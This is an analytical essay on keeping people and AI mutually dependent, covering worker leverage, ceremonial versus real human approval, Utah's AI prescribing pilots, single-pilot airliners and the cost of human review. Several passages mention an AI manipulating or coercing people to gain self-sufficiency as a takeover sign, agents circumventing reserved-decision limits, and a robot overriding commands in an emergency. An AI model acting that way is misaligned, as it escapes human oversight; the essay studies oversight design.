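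How much power the workers had would depend partly on how many were needed. Lee thinks that keeping such a society going would take tens of millions of people, working in mines, in forests and on telephone poles. That many workers would be hard to replace if they went on strike. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough. In that case, whoever controlled the AI could choose those few for their loyalty and pay them well, and would have no practical need for the other eight billion people.

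A hostile AI system that depends on people also has a motive to end that dependence. Cotra points out that such a system could manipulate or coerce people into building what it lacks, perhaps in secret. Attempts to become more self-sufficient could be one warning sign that an AI system is trying to take over.

### Why relying on AI gives people no hold over it

When people depend on AI that does not depend on them, whoever controls the AI gains leverage over them, or the AI itself does if nobody controls it. People gain leverage only from what the other side would lose without them, so tying their lives more closely to AI does not by itself make them safer.

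In another 2026 article for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra tells the difference by comparing what a sector would lose without its people with what it would lose without its machines. Farming would produce nothing without people and probably less than a tenth of what it does now without modern machines, so both matter a great deal. Cotra uses "parity" for the point at which losing the AI systems would slow a sector more than losing the people. People would still have valuable work to withhold at that point. "Supremacy" is the point at which removing the people would increase output, as it already does in chess. A strike would then improve production, however much the strikers relied on what the sector produced.

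Suppose a hospital uses one company's AI to read scans, order drugs and schedule staff, and would have to close without it. The company, which earns only 1% of its revenue from the hospital, could double its price, and the hospital would probably have to pay. The hospital would have more bargaining power if it could switch to another supplier or keep running without AI for a month.

The company depends on its customers as a group, because they pay for everything it does. This gives them some influence even if none of them works for it. But the hospital's money ultimately comes from patients and taxpayers, most of whom earn it by working. If AI took over their work too, they could keep their influence as customers only if they had another income that neither the company nor the state could easily take away.

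## Keeping people and machines dependent on each other on purpose

A hospital could pay for enough staff and skills to run for a month without AI, even though it may never need them. A more ambitious version of this idea would make some work impossible to complete without informed human participation, even where a machine could do it alone. Coactive design starts from existing dependencies, whereas this proposal would create one where none remained. For example, an agent might choose a patient's drugs as well as any doctor, but the hospital's system would not send the order until a doctor who understood the case had contributed to it.

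The argument has four premises:

1. People who take part in the work can notice harm and stop it.
2. They lose that ability if they don't use it.
3. An organisation can preserve the ability at a bearable cost.
4. Organisations will go on paying that cost even if competitors stop.

The evidence for the second premise is stronger for newcomers than for experts. Whether the other premises hold depends mostly on the kind of work and on how people take part in it.

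Two papers from 2025 defend something close to the proposal. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors, argues that the risks to people increase as people give up more control. It opposes building agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Zou and colleagues want human-agent systems to come before autonomous ones, and would measure progress in AI by how well it works with people.

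The people who handled the false alarm had other evidence to check, enough training to interpret it, and a few minutes to do so. Someone who lacked any one of these would have been much less useful, even if the rules required their involvement.

### Real dependence and ceremonial approval

A rule that people must be involved can create real dependence or only a formality. We can tell which by asking what happens if the person does nothing, and what happens if the person agrees without understanding the work.

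| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | If the person doesn't understand |
|---|---|---|
| The machine waits for approval | The work stops | The person approves, and the work goes ahead |
| The machine allows ten minutes for objections | The work goes ahead | The work goes ahead |
| The person can stop the machine at any time | The work goes ahead | The work goes ahead |
| The person must give an answer before seeing the machine's | The work stops | The two answers often differ, which reveals the problem |

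Only the last arrangement depends on a person who understands the work. When a machine only has to wait for approval, the person approving doesn't need to know anything, so approval easily becomes a formality.

A machine can also be under human control without depending on people. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in September 2026 in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model that followed the code perfectly could still do a whole job alone for years, and the people able to stop it might no longer know enough about the work to tell when they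 should.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing how to withdraw doctors from routine prescribing. The state can temporarily suspend some of its rules to let a company try a new use of AI, and it had four medical pilots by October 2026, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). One of them, run by Nolla Health, began that month. Its AI system examines patients' photographs of their faces and prescribes creams for mild to moderate acne.

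Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review in the pilot. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. Doctors then review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and from then on they check a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the second stage as about 500 further patients. In both accounts, prescriptions must wait for a doctor only during the first stage, so the pilot is designed to end its initial dependence on doctors.

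The first stage can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors find nothing seriously wrong in 100 prescriptions, the state can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 3%. If they find nothing in 500, the limit is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctors miss nothing. Weekly sampling would take a long time to find rarer mistakes. Suppose the company issues 400 prescriptions a week, doctors check 20 of them, and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. On average, a bad prescription would go out every two and a half weeks, but one would appear in the sample only about once a year, the length of the pilot.

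This may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. Nolla also tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and patients have weekly check-ins where they can report a bad reaction even if no doctor has sampled their case.

In an older pilot with higher stakes, a company called Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including ones for blood pressure and diabetes. Its doctors are to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The regulators refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP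 Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

That is a good reason only if the doctor can see the relevant information. The system relied on a record of the drugs pharmacies had dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such a record lacks blood tests, blood pressure readings and doctors' notes. A doctor working from the same record could notice a bad drug interaction but not that the patient's kidneys had begun to fail.

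The memorandum rejected a requirement for either the patient's full medical record or a telehealth visit because many people would lose access, including some of the 22% of Utah adults without a regular primary care provider. It also noted that in ordinary practice a covering doctor often works through a queue of refills with little individual review. Some of the human participation that AI would replace was therefore already close to a formality. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and ask those who declined why.

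Between January and September, Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests. Nonalgorithmic reports that 13 of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns on which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed requests, the rate was above 2%. Doctronic reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, and Utah has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the data. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes the company's co-founder as saying that doctors were in the loop during the first stage "but the AI is still doing all the work". The 13 disagreements suggest that the doctors' reviews were still useful, even if reviewing took much less time than prescribing.

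### The second pilot

Aviation has a stricter test for removing a person. Aircraft manufacturers proposed that one pilot could fly an airliner during the cruise while the other slept, perhaps as a step towards flights with only one pilot. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, required either arrangement to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot crews. It commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

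The study concluded in June 2025 that equal safety between one pilot and two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits (quoted in AIN, *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*, 2025). Having only one pilot awake during the cruise did not meet that standard either, FLYER reports. The unsolved problems included drowsiness, fatigue, a pilot falling ill, and having nobody to cross-check decisions (AFM.aero, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025).

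This doesn't prove that one pilot would be less safe. Crashes are so rare that equal safety is very hard to demonstrate. If two-pilot crews had one fatal accident in 5 million flights, a new arrangement would need about 15 million flights without one to give 95% confidence that it was no worse. Regulators can't run that experiment, so they have to ask what would replace each of the second pilot's jobs. EASA has mentioned help from the ground, cockpits that reduce the workload, and systems that can cope if the pilot is incapacitated.

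The case supports keeping a person in an already useful role more than it supports creating a new role. It also partly concerns people depending on each other, since the second pilot checks the first as well as the machine. But it shows how an organisation can keep paying for human participation under competition. Every airline covered by the rule has to pay for two pilots, so none can undercut the others by dropping one. The rule can end if someone demonstrates equal safety.

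### How to keep people engaged, and how each method fails

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep overseers alert and skilled. The simplest is to reserve certain decisions for people, such as any payment above $10,000. This spares people hundreds of trivial approvals, but an agent can get round the limit unintentionally, such as by paying a supplier in four instalments of $4,000. A program could catch this by adding up the instalments. It is harder to detect when an agent largely makes a reserved decision itself by giving the person three options of which only one is any good.

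Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's makes them less likely to be swayed by it and leaves a record of what they thought. This works better for a doctor looking at a scan than for someone reviewing a task that would take 40 hours by hand. That reviewer could instead spend ten minutes writing down roughly what the result should look like and what would make them reject it. The method fails if busy people type anything just to see the machine's answer. Designers have to hide the person's answer from the machine, or the machine may echo it, as GPT-4 appeared to do in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

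Regular work without AI can preserve skills, but an organisation will be tempted to schedule it for quiet days and easy cases, which prepare people least for an emergency. Customers may also get worse results while staff practise. In the study of US veterans' facilities, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about four percentage points. If doctors there did one examination in ten without it, about four patients in every 1,000 would leave with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Practising on old cases or in a simulator avoids this, though people may concentrate harder when they know it is an exercise.

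Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports already do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A reviewer who misses too many may need a break, a different task or more training. But small tests are imprecise, since someone who catches eight out of ten planted errors might have a true detection rate from 44% to 97%. The people planting errors can only include kinds they have thought of, and they must remove the errors before they do harm. If catching planted errors affects pay, reviewers may start rejecting good work to be safe. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance.

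When an organisation withdraws human review of a machine's work in stages, later cases may differ from those already reviewed, and an update can change the machine after it has passed review. The stages should therefore depend on results and be reversible. Utah's plan for Doctronic requires consistent safety before the company moves to the next stage. Returning to full review after a major update would be a sensible addition, but this would work only if the company still had enough doctors familiar with the work.

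Methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. If reviewers approve everything faster and faster, they may have stopped looking, or the agent may have improved. Planting errors in the work would help to tell which. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work, because testing reviewers' attention can't correct for a bonus that rewards volume.

### The price of participation

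Suppose an agent takes one hour to do a task that used to take a person 40 hours, and a person then spends four hours reviewing the result. Review takes up 80% of the five hours. If a new model does the task in six minutes, the total falls only to 4.1 hours, and review takes up 98% of it. A competitor that skipped review would be five times as fast with the old model and 41 times as fast with the new one.

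The cost looks much lower compared with the old way of working, when each task took 40 hours of labour instead of four. Suppose the company also has its staff do one task in 20 entirely by hand, to stay in practice. Human time then averages 5.8 hours per task, still about a seventh of what it was. The company can clearly afford this, but it will judge its costs against its competitors' rather than against what it used to spend.

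Zou and colleagues give a formula for deciding how much human involvement is worth having. The net value of a system is

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of a successful task, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of the people involved and C_e is the cost of errors. Suppose a success is worth $1,000, a failure costs $2,000 and review costs $150. Review raises today's success rate from 90% to 96%, and a better agent's from 98% to 99%.

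| | Value per task without review | Value per task with review |
|---|---|---|
| Today's agent | $700 | $730 |
| Better agent | $940 | $820 |

Human review is worth paying for today, but with the better agent it loses $120 a task. Zou and colleagues accept that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves. Their argument therefore justifies keeping people involved during a transition, but not once human review costs more than it is worth.

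Someone who wants to keep them anyway has to point to benefits missing from the formula. One is protection against a disaster so rare that it hardly affects average error costs. At 10,000 tasks a year, review would lose the company $1.2 million, so to be worth it, review would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster by at least 1.2 percentage points. Another possible benefit is that people who are needed keep some bargaining power. But this benefit goes to workers and citizens, and the company may prefer them to have less. Companies therefore have little reason to pay for it voluntarily, so the proposal's fourth premise is the weakest unless a rule binds all companies.

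### When waiting for a person does harm

Keeping humans involved can also lead to deaths. Utah's AI office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Waits for a new doctor in the state can last weeks or months, and some patients run out of medicine while they wait. Faster renewals would prevent only some of those deaths, since people also skip medicines because of price, side effects or forgetting.

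Suppose an AI system would make ten harmful mistakes in 1,000 prescription renewals, and doctors reviewing its decisions would catch seven. If waiting for the doctors causes two patients to miss enough doses to suffer similar harm, review protects a net five people. If the system improves to two harmful mistakes in 1,000, doctors will catch one or two, and on average the delay will do more harm than the review prevents.

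Driving is a clearer case. In Waymo's own safety data, which covered 127 million driverless miles to September 2025, its cars had about 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Suppose Waymo gave one mile in 20 to human drivers to keep them in practice. Its serious crashes would rise by about half, from nine to nearly 14 for every 100 that human drivers would have had. The increase would be smaller if the drivers were careful, because the comparison includes drunk and tired ones. Waymo's cars also still get remote help from people. But it would be hard to defend injuring more passengers and pedestrians to preserve a skill that the service seldom needs.

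Obeying a person can be dangerous too. Mirsky describes five steps a machine could use to decide whether to obey. It keeps a standing goal such as safety, works out the person's current goal, infers their plan for reaching it, and checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal. If it does, the machine can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command. In one of Mirsky's examples, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire.

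Microsoft's draft code would presumably forbid a robot from exceeding its limits in an emergency, since it requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A guide dog's refusal to step into traffic would be easier to reconcile with the code, because the dog stops doing something, while the robot goes beyond what people have allowed. A strict rule would do harm in a real fire. But a machine that may break its limits in an emergency can also break them when it is mistaken or deceived about the emergency. The strict rule is better if false emergencies are more common or more damaging than real ones.

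### Three objections

Ben Green makes the most serious objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Green found that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them. The policies then give false assurance, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm in the belief that somebody will catch its mistakes. An ineffective safeguard can therefore be worse than none if the agency would otherwise have rejected the algorithm. The policies can also shift blame from the agency and the developer to the staff who are supposed to intervene.

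Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Supporters of deliberate interdependence should accept the demand for evidence. If reviewers miss most of the errors planted to test them, the organisation should change the reviewers' role or stop using the system.

An organisation can also make someone responsible without requiring a signature. Doctronic's terms said it could not be liable for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, Utah's AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. For the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from limiting its liability for physical, medical or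 legal harm in its terms of service. Patients can therefore seek compensation from the company whether or not a doctor looked at the prescription.

A different objection is that deliberate dependence is make-work. When American railways replaced steam engines with diesels, union agreements kept firemen in many cabs for decades, though diesels had no fire to tend. The unions argued that a second person was a useful lookout, which is similar to the argument for a second pilot. The distinction depends on whether the second person improves safety, which people can investigate. Someone whose contribution makes no difference will probably notice, and may stop taking the job seriously.

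Make-work also gives people little power. If an organisation needs people only because a rule requires it, whoever can repeal the rule can end the dependence without losing anything. Engineers could make this harder, for example by dividing the key that authorises an action among several people, so that a leader could not remove them quietly. But this only delays someone who can replace the whole system.

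The last objection is that competitors will drop human participation and win. This is largely true of voluntary schemes, since the competitor in the earlier example goes from five times as fast to 41 times as fast. Two-pilot crews survive because the law requires them. But a national law would not bind companies abroad, and the disadvantage of keeping it would grow as machines improved. Zou and colleagues reply that people need to take part only at critical decision points, which would reduce the delay. That helps if the organisation knows in advance which points are critical.

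*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* has a partial answer to all three objections. Limits on what an agent can do may protect people even when nobody is paying attention, and they don't create pointless jobs or slow down work within the limits. An agent without access to a company's bank account can't empty it, however tired the reviewer is. But this is an argument for restricting machines, and it doesn't require people to take part in everything machines do within those limits.

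### Where people should stay necessary

The proposal is best supported where failures are rare but severe, where people have information the machine lacks and time to use it, and where every competitor faces the same rule. Airline crews come close to meeting these conditions, although part of their value still comes from the machine's limitations. The case is also strong for police and soldiers, because it can be worth preserving many people's ability to refuse an unlawful order even if machines would make fewer mistakes, provided those people would in fact refuse.

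The case for deliberately keeping people and machines dependent on each other is weakest where the machine is clearly better, mistakes are easy to reverse or waiting does harm. This includes most driving, and low-risk prescriptions once the system has a good record. A single rule for a whole profession would therefore be too blunt. In its memorandum, Utah's AI office proposed separate safeguards for several higher-risk kinds of drug on Doctronic's list. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on blood thinners such as apixaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days, and have current laboratory results on file. The AI could not keep renewing those drugs alone, and the visit and blood tests would provide information missing from pharmacy records.
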